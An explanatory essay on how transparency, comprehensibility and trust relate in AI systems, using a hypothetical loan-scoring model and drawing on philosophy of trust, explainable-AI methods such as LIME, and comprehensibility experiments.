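# Transparency, Comprehensibility and Trust in AI Systems

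## What does it mean to trust an AI system?

Trusting an AI system means being willing to depend on its output without checking every step. Researchers and regulators often hold that this kind of trust requires transparency, meaning that the relevant facts about a system, or about the organisation behind it, are available to anyone who looks. The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, for instance, list transparency as a requirement. Others argue that people may not understand the facts available to them, and that trust depends on comprehensibility, which is how well a particular group of people can understand and use those facts.

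Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a machine-learning model, a program that learns its behaviour from past data instead of following written rules. The model uses an applicant's income, debts and repayment history to estimate the chance that the applicant will repay, and this estimate is the score. The model calculates it using parameters, which are numbers that the training process adjusted until the scores fitted the bank's old loans. A model may have anywhere from a dozen parameters to many millions. The bank refuses one applicant a loan because their score falls below its threshold.

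When a bank's model rejects an application, the applicant sees the refusal but not how the model reached it. The model is a black box to the applicant, and it may be one to the bank's own staff as well, since an engineer can read every parameter and still not know why the application scored low. The term therefore covers systems that are too complex to follow as well as systems that a company keeps hidden.

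When the applicant asks for a reason, the bank runs a second program, which probes the model and reports that a short credit history and a high card balance lowered the score. This is a post-hoc explanation, which either a separate method or the system itself can produce after the output. It is faithful to the extent that those two items did lower the score. If the score was low mainly because of the applicant's postcode, the explanation is wrong, even if it sounds sensible.

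### Trust and reliance

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work. Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what else it requires. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) describes it as dependence on good will. She imagines a local shop where someone has poisoned the food. Customers with nowhere else to go will keep buying there, perhaps counting on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off, but they are now relying on the shop without trusting it. Her other example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, his neighbours might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

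Katherine Hawley, a later philosopher, drew the same contrast using a shelf, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* recounts. If the shelf gives way under a vase, it makes sense to feel disappointed but not betrayed. But Hawley doesn't think good will is what turns reliance into trust, and some cases support her. A confidence trickster, for example, relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. Hawley thinks the difference is commitment. If a colleague habitually brings too much lunch and you eat the leftovers, you have no complaint on a day when there are none, unless the two of you had planned to eat together.

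On either account, the bank is a more natural object of the loan applicant's trust than the model. The model has no good will to withhold and has made no promises, so if it misreads the application, it fails in the way the shelf fails. The bank has made promises, at least if it advertises fair assessment, and an applicant who loses a loan because of a fault the bank knew about can rightly feel wronged. The philosopher Karen Jones restricts trust to things with wills, but she includes firms and government bodies among them. She also writes that only agents, "natural or artificial", can be trusted, which leaves open the possibility of trusting an AI system. Philosophers still dispute whether an AI system can be trustworthy.

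Most research on AI uses a thinner notion of trust, which comes from psychology. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) defines trust in terms of a "contract", meaning any specific thing a user expects a model to do. A person trusts the model when they believe it will keep to the contract and accept the risk that it will not. This risk is essential to trust and differs from person to person. The loan officer risks lending to someone who defaults, while the applicant risks an undeserved refusal or higher interest rate. A volunteer who tries a program on a trivial task risks nothing, and the paper concludes that asking such a volunteer "do you trust it?" measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. This is a serious objection because asking is the easiest way to run an experiment.

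In this thinner sense, people can trust a model just as they can trust a bank. This sense shares one feature with the richer notion, which the philosopher Onora O'Neill described for public institutions in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002): "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust." For example, an officer who recalculates every score by hand is not trusting the model.

### Trust, trustworthiness and well-placed trust

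Trust is an attitude held by the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of whatever that person depends on. Something is trustworthy in some matter if it deserves trust in that matter, whether or not anyone trusts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* starts from this distinction, but according to *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022), researchers often conflate the two or define one in terms of the other.

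People can easily trust a system that isn't trustworthy, or distrust one that is. A bank can get its officers to trust a useless model by giving it an attractive interface, and it can build an excellent model that no officer will use. Jacovi and Miller cite a medical case in which the interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy. Trustworthiness also depends on the task, so we can't say whether a model is trustworthy without specifying what it will be used for. O'Neill might trust her doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack, and the loan model might predict defaults well overall while scoring some group of applicants too low.

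People place trust well when they trust what deserves it and withhold trust from what does not. O'Neill has long argued that we should aim for this rather than for more trust. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she points out that the people who handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff already had too much trust. In *What ought we do?*, a Holberg Prize interview, she says that opinion polls asking people how much they trust an institution don't show whether trusting it is a good idea.

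Trust can also match a system's trustworthiness by luck. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, distinguish well-grounded trust, which corresponds to how trustworthy the system really is, from justified trust, which rests on good evidence. Either can occur without the other. An officer who trusts a bad model because of convincing but forged performance reports has justified trust that is not well-grounded, while one who trusts a good model because of its logo has well-grounded trust that is not justified.

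To exclude the officer with the logo, Jacovi and Miller call trust "warranted" only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Their test is to measure the officer's trust before and after changing the model's quality, either by making the model much worse or by replacing it with one that is always right. If the trust has not changed, something other than the model's quality was causing it. The test does not specify how the officer should find out that the quality has changed, though explanation is one possible way.

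### Where the claim about explanation came from

The claim examined here is that explaining AI to people makes them trust it. Researchers were working on explanations for AI programs in the 1970s, but the modern form of the claim comes mostly from two documents from 2016.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) were concerned that people will not use a model if they do not trust it or its predictions. They distinguished between trusting a single prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use, and argued that both depend on how well a person understands the model's behaviour. They considered accuracy figures insufficient because a model can perform well on test data but poorly in real use.

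Their remedy was a method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which produces post-hoc explanations for any model without looking inside it. For the refused loan it would go roughly as follows. A program makes many altered copies of the application, with some of the items removed, and runs each copy through the bank's model. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. It then fits a far simpler model to the resulting scores, typically a weighted sum of a few items, and the weights serve as the explanation: so much down for the short credit history, so much up for the steady salary. If f is the bank's model and g the simple stand-in, LIME looks for the g that minimises

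L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g imitates f around the application in question, π sets how much weight each altered copy gets according to its closeness, and Ω grows with the complexity of g. So one term penalises unfaithfulness and the other penalises explanations that are too complicated to read. The imitation is good only locally. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if f behaves irregularly enough even near the case at hand, there may be no faithful explanation of this simple kind.

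The best-known example in "Why Should I Trust You?" is a classifier whose explanation gives people good reason to stop trusting it. The classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and was right on 94% of the test examples. LIME showed that it depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" happened to occur in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

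The other document, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), is a call for research proposals from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. It cites LIME as one promising approach and gives a short history of the problem. Early AI programs reasoned in symbols that people could more or less read, so a trace of the steps could serve as an explanation, but these programs were expensive and brittle. Machine-learning models worked much better but were much harder to explain. DARPA wanted techniques that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" such systems. One intended user was an intelligence analyst who has to decide whether to pursue an algorithm's recommendation.

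The word "appropriately" is easily dropped. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016), a news report on DARPA's call, reduced the idea to the claim that people who cannot understand AI decisions probably won't trust them. Research papers have often made the same claim. *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) named it the explainability-trust hypothesis and argued that engineers should aim for trustworthiness instead. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of work on AI ethics, found that explainability or transparency is generally assumed to "build trust", but that the evidence about when either does is unclear. The assumption persists in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), which describes explainability as the first thing needed "to induce trustworthiness",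 a phrase that barely distinguishes trust, an attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the system.

### Raising trust and justifying it

"Explanation builds trust" can mean that explanations cause people to trust AI more. Researchers could test this psychological claim by giving explanations to half of a bank's loan officers and comparing how much the two groups trust the AI. The phrase can also mean that explanations give people good grounds for trusting AI. This is a claim about evidence, and measuring the officers' confidence would not settle it.

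The two claims can fail separately. If the officers read a fluent explanation that cites income and repayment history, but the model actually relies on postcodes, their trust rises without justification. If a faithful explanation instead reveals the postcodes, their trust falls, contrary to the psychological claim, but the explanation has helped them place their trust well. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) notes that explanations can show people when a prediction does not deserve trust, and gives this as one possible reason why experiments on the hypothesis have had mixed results.

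Ribeiro and colleagues had allowed for most of this. They said that explanations help people trust and use machine learning "if the explanations are faithful and intelligible", and the newsgroup classifier is a case of justified distrust. Jacovi and Miller make the qualification part of the usual slogan, "explanation builds trust", which makes it clumsier but much easier to defend. In their version, explanation may make a system more trustworthy, raise trust in a system that is already trustworthy, or raise distrust in one that is not, and each of these holds only relative to a stated contract.

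### The rival thesis and an objection to it

Suppose the bank publishes the model with all its parameters. Anyone could inspect them, but the applicant would understand no more than before. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, nobody can be expected to comprehend it, "even if individual weights can be inspected". The rival thesis, which generalises this point, is that people's ability to understand supports trust, and openness helps only so far as it leads to understanding. This applies to every level of openness, from the parameters of a model to the conduct of the company that runs it.

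Understanding may not be enough either. Jacovi and Miller describe one way a user can come to trust a model through its reasoning. The user must understand how the model really reasons, and that reasoning must match the user's prior idea of good reasoning on the task. An applicant who knows nothing about credit risk could follow a small decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions) and still be unable to tell whether the questions were the right ones.

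The objection to the rival thesis is that it treats understanding as a mere tool. *Contextual Trust* (2023) observes that researchers on explainable AI treat explainability and transparency as "intermediate goals" on the way to trust, and comprehensibility looks like another. It would then have instrumental value, meaning value because of what it brings about, and something else might bring about the same result more easily. Jacovi and Miller describe a second route to trust, which relies on the model's behaviour instead of its reasoning, much as patients trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. If independent experts have tested the loan model on the right cases and it has done well, the applicant may have all the grounds for trust that anyone could want without understanding how the model works. A defender of understanding can reply that such assurances are never enough without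 it. Or the defender can say that understanding has intrinsic value, meaning value for its own sake, so the bank owes the applicant an intelligible reason for the refusal even if that reason doesn't change the applicant's trust.

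## How do transparency and comprehensibility differ?

Transparency depends on what a company makes available, while comprehensibility also depends on who is trying to understand it. A software engineer may understand published code that a loan applicant cannot. Asking whether a model is comprehensible, unlike asking whether it is transparent, therefore requires saying to whom.

Suppose a small lender uses a three-line scorecard to decide who gets a loan. Applicants get 2 points if they have missed no payments in the past two years, 1 point if their debts are less than a third of their income, and 1 point if they have held the same job for three years. The lender approves anyone with at least 3 points. A larger lender uses a neural network, a model built from many simple calculating units. Its network has 70 billion weights, the parameters that set how strongly one unit affects another. Each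 lender can publish its system or keep it secret.

| System | What outsiders can inspect | What an ordinary applicant can understand |
|---|---|---|
| Published three-line scorecard | All of it | The whole rule, well enough to work out their own score |
| Published weights of a large model | All of it | Almost nothing |
| Secret scorecard described in plain words | Only the description | The description, but not whether it is true |
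| Secret large model | Nothing except its decisions | Nothing except their own result |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* quotes a remark that a system can be technically open to inspection yet so complicated that it is a black box in practice. For example, reading a large model's 70 billion published weights at one per second would take about 2,200 years without a break, and the reader would learn little, since a single weight has no meaning on its own.

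Even a short program can be incomprehensible to most readers. MOOC.fi's *What is transparency?*, part of an online course on AI ethics, shows a few dozen lines of statistical code. The code only draws 2,000 people at random from a list and marks them as the test group for an experiment, but few people could work that out from the commands alone. Legislators in some countries have discussed whether public authorities should publish code of this sort, and MOOC.fi finds it hard to see how that would increase transparency. Publication would increase transparency in the sense of availability, but it is doubtful whether many people would understand the code.

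The secret scorecard is the reverse case. The lender might tell applicants that it looks mainly at missed payments and then at debts and time in a job. Anyone can understand this explanation and act on it, but nobody outside the lender can tell whether it is true. (A language model's explanation of its own answer raises the same worry.) Credit scoring sometimes works roughly like this. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the American scoring company FICO and the credit bureau Experian suggest ways for people to improve their ratings, although FICO does not publish its formula.

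### What researchers mean by transparency and opacity

Much of the technical literature draws the distinction differently, and often uses the opposite term, opacity. Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people who use these words may mean either a property of an AI system or the situation of the people trying to find out about it.

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three forms of opacity. A company or state may keep its system secret, people may lack the technical skill to read it, or machine learning may work in a way and on a scale that even skilled people cannot follow. Burrell attributed the third form to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Publishing a system removes only the secrecy. Training or expert help can make up for a lack of skill, but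 neither enables a person to work through 70 billion weights. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, accordingly suggest that the best way to make a system transparent varies from case to case.

Lipton treats understanding as part of transparency, which "connotes some sense of understanding the mechanism by which the model works". Transparency in this sense can apply to a whole model, to its parts or to the procedure that trained it.

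A whole model is simulatable if a person can take it in all at once and, given the inputs and parameters, work through every step of the calculation in a reasonable time. The three-line scorecard easily meets this standard, but Lipton argues that no type of model meets it automatically. A linear model (a weighted sum of inputs) with enough terms, or a deep enough decision tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A tree can also have thousands of branches even though any one loan application passes through only a few, so a loan officer could follow every individual decision and still not understand the tree as a whole.

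A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as does the branch "blood pressure above 150" in a medical decision tree. Lipton warns against relying on this too much, because a model may link vaccination with a higher or a lower risk of flu depending on whether its inputs also include old age and immune deficiency. In *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020) give the simpler example of a model that sorts objects by length and weight. Weight seems to matter more if the lengths are entered in decimetres, but length seems to matter more if the same lengths are entered in metres. Anyone who took the published parameters as measures of importance would be misled, even though the model is completely open.

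Algorithmic transparency, the last of Lipton's three notions, concerns training. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will arrive at a unique solution, but when Lipton was writing they had no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. Such a guarantee might reassure an engineer who has to retrain the model every month, but it would not help an applicant understand a refusal.

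Philosophers of science met the same problem in computer simulation. Many of them start from Paul Humphreys's definition, which makes opacity relative to a person and a time. In Humphreys (2008), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, a process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if they do not then know all the elements of it that are relevant to knowledge. The same simulation can therefore be opaque to a visitor but transparent to a colleague, and it can become transparent to the visitor later. Beisbart prefers to define opacity by degree, so that a method is opaque to the extent that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

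Humphreys also suggested that a computation would become transparent if we could slow it down until a person could examine each step. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, replies that the obstacle is length, not speed. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to watch, but we can examine the code and the logs afterwards. For a complex program, checking every step may take longer than a human life. Even someone who had checked them all might not understand how the steps combine to produce the result.

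Creel divides transparency according to what a person knows:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, that is, the high-level rules by which it turns inputs into outputs. Climate modellers can lose it by adding local fixes that make the program run but have no basis in theory.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists who built the same model with two standard software packages found coding errors that nobody had noticed before they compared the results.
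- Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. When scientists send telescopes up on balloons, cosmic rays can corrupt the stored data, and no amount of reading the algorithm or the code would reveal it.

A person can have any of these without the others. For example, an engineer can trace how every unit in a small neural network responds to an image and still not know why the network classified the image correctly. If a clerk mistypes an applicant's income, the applicant needs run transparency to uncover the mistake, because even a perfect understanding of the lender's algorithm will not reveal it.

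Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of skill to focus on the opacity that skilled users face. But all three of Creel's definitions of transparency include "knowledge", and structural transparency explicitly requires more than the ability to read the code, so a published program that nobody understands would not be structurally transparent.

Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the limits of the person looking and does not respond to changes in those limits. If that is right, some systems will remain incomprehensible however much training people receive. Comprehensibility still depends partly on the reader, however, since the three-line scorecard is clear to one reader and baffling to another who cannot read English.

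### How much of the dispute is about words

Some of these definitions make comprehensibility part of transparency. The clearest example is from Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, who surveyed about 400 papers on explainable AI and consider a model transparent "if by itself it is understandable". Under this definition, a network of 70 billion weights is not transparent even if the weights are published. It also makes no sense under this definition to claim that trust depends on comprehensibility rather than transparency, because any transparent model is already comprehensible.

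If transparency means availability, the claim that trust requires transparency could turn out to be false. A computer scientist who follows Lipton and a regulator who has disclosure in mind may therefore seem to disagree about this claim while agreeing on every fact. They can find out whether they really disagree by avoiding the word "transparency" and asking whether trust requires the lender to publish its model or requires applicants to be able to follow what the lender tells them.

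Related terms are defined no more consistently. In their survey, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues distinguish understandability from comprehensibility. They define understandability as a model's capacity to make its function clear without any explanation of its internal workings, and comprehensibility as a learning algorithm's capacity to express what it has learned in a form that humans can understand. Most writers use the two terms interchangeably. The survey's more useful point is that understanding depends on both the model and the human, so its definition of explainable AI begins with the words "Given an audience".

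The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), describes transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. Under NIST's definitions, transparency can show what happened in the system, explainability can show how the system made a decision, and interpretability can show why it made that decision and what the decision means for the user. For the refused applicant, the "what" might be that the model gave a score of 41 when the threshold was 50. The "how" would be the calculation that produced 41, and the "why" would be how the applicant's short credit history relates to that calculation. A lender could keep a complete record of what happened without explaining how or why the model reached its decision.

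### Measuring comprehensibility

A regulator can check whether a lender has published its model by looking for it. Comprehensibility is harder to check, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues report that researchers normally measure the model's complexity instead, for instance by counting its rules. Such measures don't take into account who needs to understand the model.

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) sets out three criteria that Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, proposed in 1988. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also state what it has learned in symbols, as the scorecard does. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must also teach what it has learned to humans, who must then perform better than they would have by studying the same data on their own.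 Most modern machine learning aims only at the weak criterion. A loan model would meet the ultra-strong criterion if loan officers who had studied its rules judged new applications better than officers who had studied only the old loans.

Nobody had tested a system against the ultra-strong criterion, according to Muggleton and colleagues, because nobody had a workable definition of human comprehension. They took theirs from the reading tests that schools give to children: show people a text, then ask questions about it. For a program P and a population S, the comprehensibility C(S, P) is the mean accuracy with which people from S, after studying P briefly and without seeing it again, can use it to classify new cases drawn at random. For a sample of n people,

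C(S, P) ≈ (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

where a₁ is the share of new cases that the first person classifies as P would, a₂ is the second person's share, and so on.

In a hypothetical test, four loan applicants study the three-line scorecard for two minutes, hand it back and decide ten new applications each. They agree with the scorecard on 9, 8, 10 and 7 of them, so C is 34/40, or 0.85. Four loan officers do the same and agree on 10, 10, 9 and 10, so their C is 39/40, or 0.975. The same scorecard is therefore more comprehensible to the officers than to the applicants. If the applicants then study a printout of the large model's weights, they can only guess, and they will score about 0.5 if half the applications deserve approval.

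So a C of 0.5 can mean that nobody has understood anything. If the lender approves nine applications out of ten, even someone who always answers "approve" will score 0.9. We can therefore conclude little from C without a baseline. Muggleton and colleagues use C(S, E) as the baseline, which is the accuracy of people who have studied only a set of examples E. If M(E) is the program a machine has learned from those examples, the ultra-strong criterion requires C(S, M(E)) to be higher than C(S, E).

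Their programs came from inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning whose systems learn rules written in logic. In one program, p holds between X and Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. The reader has to work out that p means "grandparent". In the first experiment, 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, all with some training in logic programming, studied four family relations of this kind. They answered seven questions about each and tried to name it.

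The hardest relation was "ancestor", which only 32 of the 78 students named correctly. Its program has four lines but is recursive, meaning that it defines ancestors partly in terms of ancestors. The program for "grandparent" is about as long, but 50 students named it, so a line count would not have shown the difference in difficulty. Students who named the ancestor program correctly averaged 5.75 out of 7 on its questions, compared with 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name, although the researchers acknowledge that answering the questions well may have helped students find the name. The audience also mattered. In a pilot study with 16 computer science students at Imperial College London, who had a stronger background in this kind of programming, 13 got every question right.

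The experiment was less strict than the definition, which requires people to answer questions about the program without seeing it again. The program appeared again beside the first question. The researchers also excluded six students who had answered "don't know" to more than half the questions, and leaving out those who understood least will have raised the averages.

The second experiment tested the ultra-strong criterion. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as fictitious chemistry, so that students could not use what they knew about families, and gave 22 students positive and negative examples. Only one worked out the rule. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new cases. After they read the rules that a learning system called Metagol had found, their average rose to 5.24. Another 21 students, who saw the rules without first looking for them, averaged 4.33, which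 was not significantly different from 5.24.

Five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would have produced an average higher than 1.76. Many students had probably declined to answer, and the improvement may be partly because they became more willing to try. Still, the improved average of 5.24 is well above chance, and these students could use a rule that nearly all of them had failed to discover.

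### When an explanation makes people worse

The same line of research soon produced a case in which explanations did harm. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which people learned a game with the same structure as noughts and crosses but a different appearance. Two players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A learning program had worked out rules for winning in one, two or three moves. During training, all participants found out which moves were right, and half also received explanations in words and pictures based on the program's rules.

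The researchers defined the effect of an explanation as

E = C(with explanation) − C(without explanation)

and called the explanation harmful if E is negative. They compared two groups of 29 people recruited online. In positions that a player could win in two moves, those who had received explanations did better than the others (p = 0.028, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 3% of the time if explanations had no effect). In positions winnable in one move, explanations made no difference. In positions that took three moves to win, people who had received explanations did worse than they had before the training (p = 0.005).

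The rule for winning in two moves is fairly short. The player must make a move that gives them two pairs and leaves their opponent with none, where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty. The rule for winning in three moves is longer because it contains the two-move rule. The player must make a move that gives them exactly one pair, such that after the opponent's reply the player has no pairs left but can apply the two-move rule.

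Ai and colleagues explain the results by what working memory, the store that holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment, can take in. They picture a learner as searching through all the rule sets that the explanation might amount to. If there are m templates for a clause, p basic terms and at most j conditions in each clause, then the number of possible rule sets with n clauses is

mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

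In the game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so each additional clause multiplies the possibilities by 4 × 2³, or 32. The researchers concluded from participants' written descriptions of their strategies that people recruited online could cope with two clauses (about a thousand possibilities) and a group of university students with four (about a million). The three-move rule, written out in full, has seven clauses, which makes about 34 billion possibilities, and nobody in either group described it well. The researchers think that people learned part of the rule and played worse as a result.

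Applying a rule takes effort beyond that of learning it. Ai and colleagues estimate the effort of applying a rule by counting the symbols a person has to handle, so a board with nine places counts as 10, one for each place and one for the board. They predict that an explanation helps only if following it takes less effort than solving the problem directly. This would account for the one-move positions, where people can just look for the winning move.

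The exact limits deserve little confidence. The researchers estimated them from the same participants whose results the limits were meant to explain, and the comparison of performance included only nine students, two of whom had trained without explanations. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect. Still, the fall in performance on three-move positions suggests that disclosure can do harm, even when the rules are correct and researchers have put them into English and illustrated them.

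Difficult material can be easier to understand when it is taught in a better order. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught novices merge sort, a method of sorting a list by merging shorter lists that are already in order. People understood more when they learned merging before sorting. The format of an explanation can matter too. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez cites an experiment in which 51 business students did better on credit-scoring problems with decision tables than with decision trees or lists of rules, though he considers the sample too narrow to support strong conclusions. So C may be low because the bank has explained its model badly, rather than because the model is too difficult for its customers to understand.

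A high C also has limits, because people can apply a rule without seeing any sense in it. In an example from Kovalerchuk and colleagues, a medical model puts a patient in class 1 if one measurement is above 5, another is below 7 and a third is above 10. A doctor could apply this rule perfectly, and know that it had been accurate on past patients, without any idea why it should work.

### The cost of an easier explanation

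C(S, P) also compares people's answers with the program they have studied, which may itself be a simplified account of something else. If the larger lender gives applicants a three-line summary of its network, they may fully understand the summary and still be wrong about the network. LIME's penalties for unfaithfulness and complexity are meant to balance faithfulness against simplicity.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the three-line summary agrees with the network on 85% of applications and that applicants apply the summary correctly 90% of the time. An applicant will predict the network's decision if the summary and the applicant are both right, or if both are wrong and the errors cancel out. If the errors are independent, the chance of a correct prediction is 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10, or 0.78. A thirty-line summary might agree with the network on 97% of applications, but if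 applicants apply it correctly only 70% of the time, their chance falls to 0.97 × 0.70 + 0.03 × 0.30, or about 0.69. Applicants therefore predict the network more accurately with the shorter summary, even though it agrees with the network less often. An auditor who always applies the summaries correctly would be right 97% of the time with the longer one and 85% with the shorter.

Páez argues that a less accurate account of a system can legitimately give people a better understanding of it. An explanation in the traditional scientific sense has to be true, and he thinks we usually cannot have one for black-box models. The standard for understanding is less strict. A subway map misstates the distances between stations and the positions of the tunnels, which makes it easier for passengers to find their way, as long as the lines, stations and interchanges are right. Scientists rely on idealised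 models for the same reason. Páez calls such models "true enough", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin.

Another philosopher, Duncan Pritchard, gives an example that suggests understanding does require true beliefs. If I believe that vandals burned down my house when faulty wiring caused the fire, I do not understand why it burned down. Páez responds with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate why a bridge collapsed. Newtonian physics is, strictly speaking, false, but we would hardly say that the engineer cannot understand the collapse.

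Both examples are convincing, and they are compatible if what matters is which claims are false. Some philosophers Páez discusses hold that only the central claims in an understanding need to be true. The engineer's theory identifies the right forces but is slightly inaccurate about them, whereas the homeowner has the wrong cause. A summary of the loan network that leaves out a hundred minor influences is like the engineer's theory. One that cites credit history when the network relied on the applicant's postcode is like the story about the vandals, however easy it is to follow.

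Páez adds that whoever uses a simplified model must know where it stops being reliable. Passengers who know that the subway map distorts distances will not use it to decide whether to walk. Similarly, if the lender's summary works for people with salaries but not for the self-employed, a self-employed applicant needs to know that before relying on it.

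## Is a transparent system thereby a trustworthy one?

Publishing a lending rule does not change the decisions it produces, so a rule that turned away good borrowers while it was secret will still turn them away once it is public. This is the simplest reason to think that transparency and trustworthiness are independent, meaning that a system can have either without the other.

The published three-line scorecard may, for instance, be bad at its job. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people apply to the small lender, and 800 of them would repay. The scorecard approves 700 people, of whom 590 repay and 110 default. It refuses the other 300, although 210 of them would have repaid. It is therefore right about 680 applicants, whereas the lender would have been right about 800 by approving everybody. The larger lender receives 1,000 similar applications and uses a neural network that nobody outside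 the company can inspect. The network approves 760 of the 800 people who would repay and refuses 170 of the 200 who would not, so it is right about 930 applicants, 250 more than the published scorecard.

An open rule can also be unfair. The scorecard gives a point for three years in the same job, so a parent who has just returned to work after two years at home doesn't receive it, even if such parents repay as often as anyone else. Every applicant can read this rule, which may help the parent to complain, but the parent's score is still a point lower.

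The secret network is the harder case to accept. We know it is right 93% of the time only because the example stipulates it, and a real applicant would want to know who had measured this and how. But that is a doubt about the applicant's evidence, and the network could be just as accurate if nobody had measured its accuracy. A more serious doubt is whether a lender that keeps its network secret can deserve trust, however well the network performs. The answer depends on what trustworthiness requires.

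### What each property requires

Hayes, van de Poel and Steen hold that transparency requires information that is available, accessible, understandable and relevant, for some audience and purpose, so their definition includes comprehensibility. Openness alone requires only disclosure and access. Trustworthiness has a separate list of requirements.

| Property | Requirement | What it means for a lender |
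|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Disclosure | The lender publishes its rule, or records of its decisions |
| Transparency | Access | People who want to look can do so without a lawsuit |
| Trustworthiness | Competence | The rule can tell people who will repay from people who won't |
| Trustworthiness | Reliability | It does so consistently, next year as well as this year |
| Trustworthiness, on richer accounts | Honesty | What the lender tells applicants is true |
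| Trustworthiness, on richer accounts | Commitment | The lender keeps its promise of fair assessment even when breaking it would pay |

A lender could be competent and reliable in complete secrecy. Honesty is more closely related to transparency, but a lender can say nothing about its network without lying, or publish a great deal and still mislead people by what it leaves out. Secrecy becomes dishonest when the lender has promised to be open or lets applicants believe something it knows is false.

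Even if transparency and trustworthiness are distinct properties, transparency could be part of what "trustworthy" means, evidence that a system is trustworthy, or something that helps make it trustworthy.

### Part of the definition

The EU High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists transparency as one of seven requirements that AI systems should meet "in order to be deemed trustworthy". Transparency here covers openness about the data, the system and the business model, as well as explanations suited to the people concerned. Users should also know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are. The other six requirements concern human oversight, robustness and safety, privacy, fairness, the effects on society and the environment, and accountability.

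By this standard, transparency is necessary for trustworthiness but not sufficient. The secret network is not trustworthy, however accurate it is, but a transparent system could still fail the other six requirements. The published scorecard, for example, would do badly on accuracy, which the guidelines include under robustness, and its rule about jobs might fail the fairness requirement.

If "trustworthy" partly means "transparent", then telling a loan applicant that trustworthy systems are transparent also gives them no reason to care about transparency. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) raise a similar objection to Jacovi and Miller, who treat each of the European requirements as a possible contract between a user and a model. On that view, a person might trust a model to be accurate, to protect privacy or to be transparent. Ferrario and Loi argue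 that it begs the question to say that explainability contributes to trustworthiness simply because someone has put it in the contract.

A contract can make transparency part of what it means to be trustworthy. If a lender has promised to show applicants how it scores them, keeping the method secret breaks that promise and makes the lender untrustworthy to that extent. Where there is no such promise, and no legal or moral duty to disclose, the case for transparency has to rest on its being evidence of trustworthiness or a cause of it.

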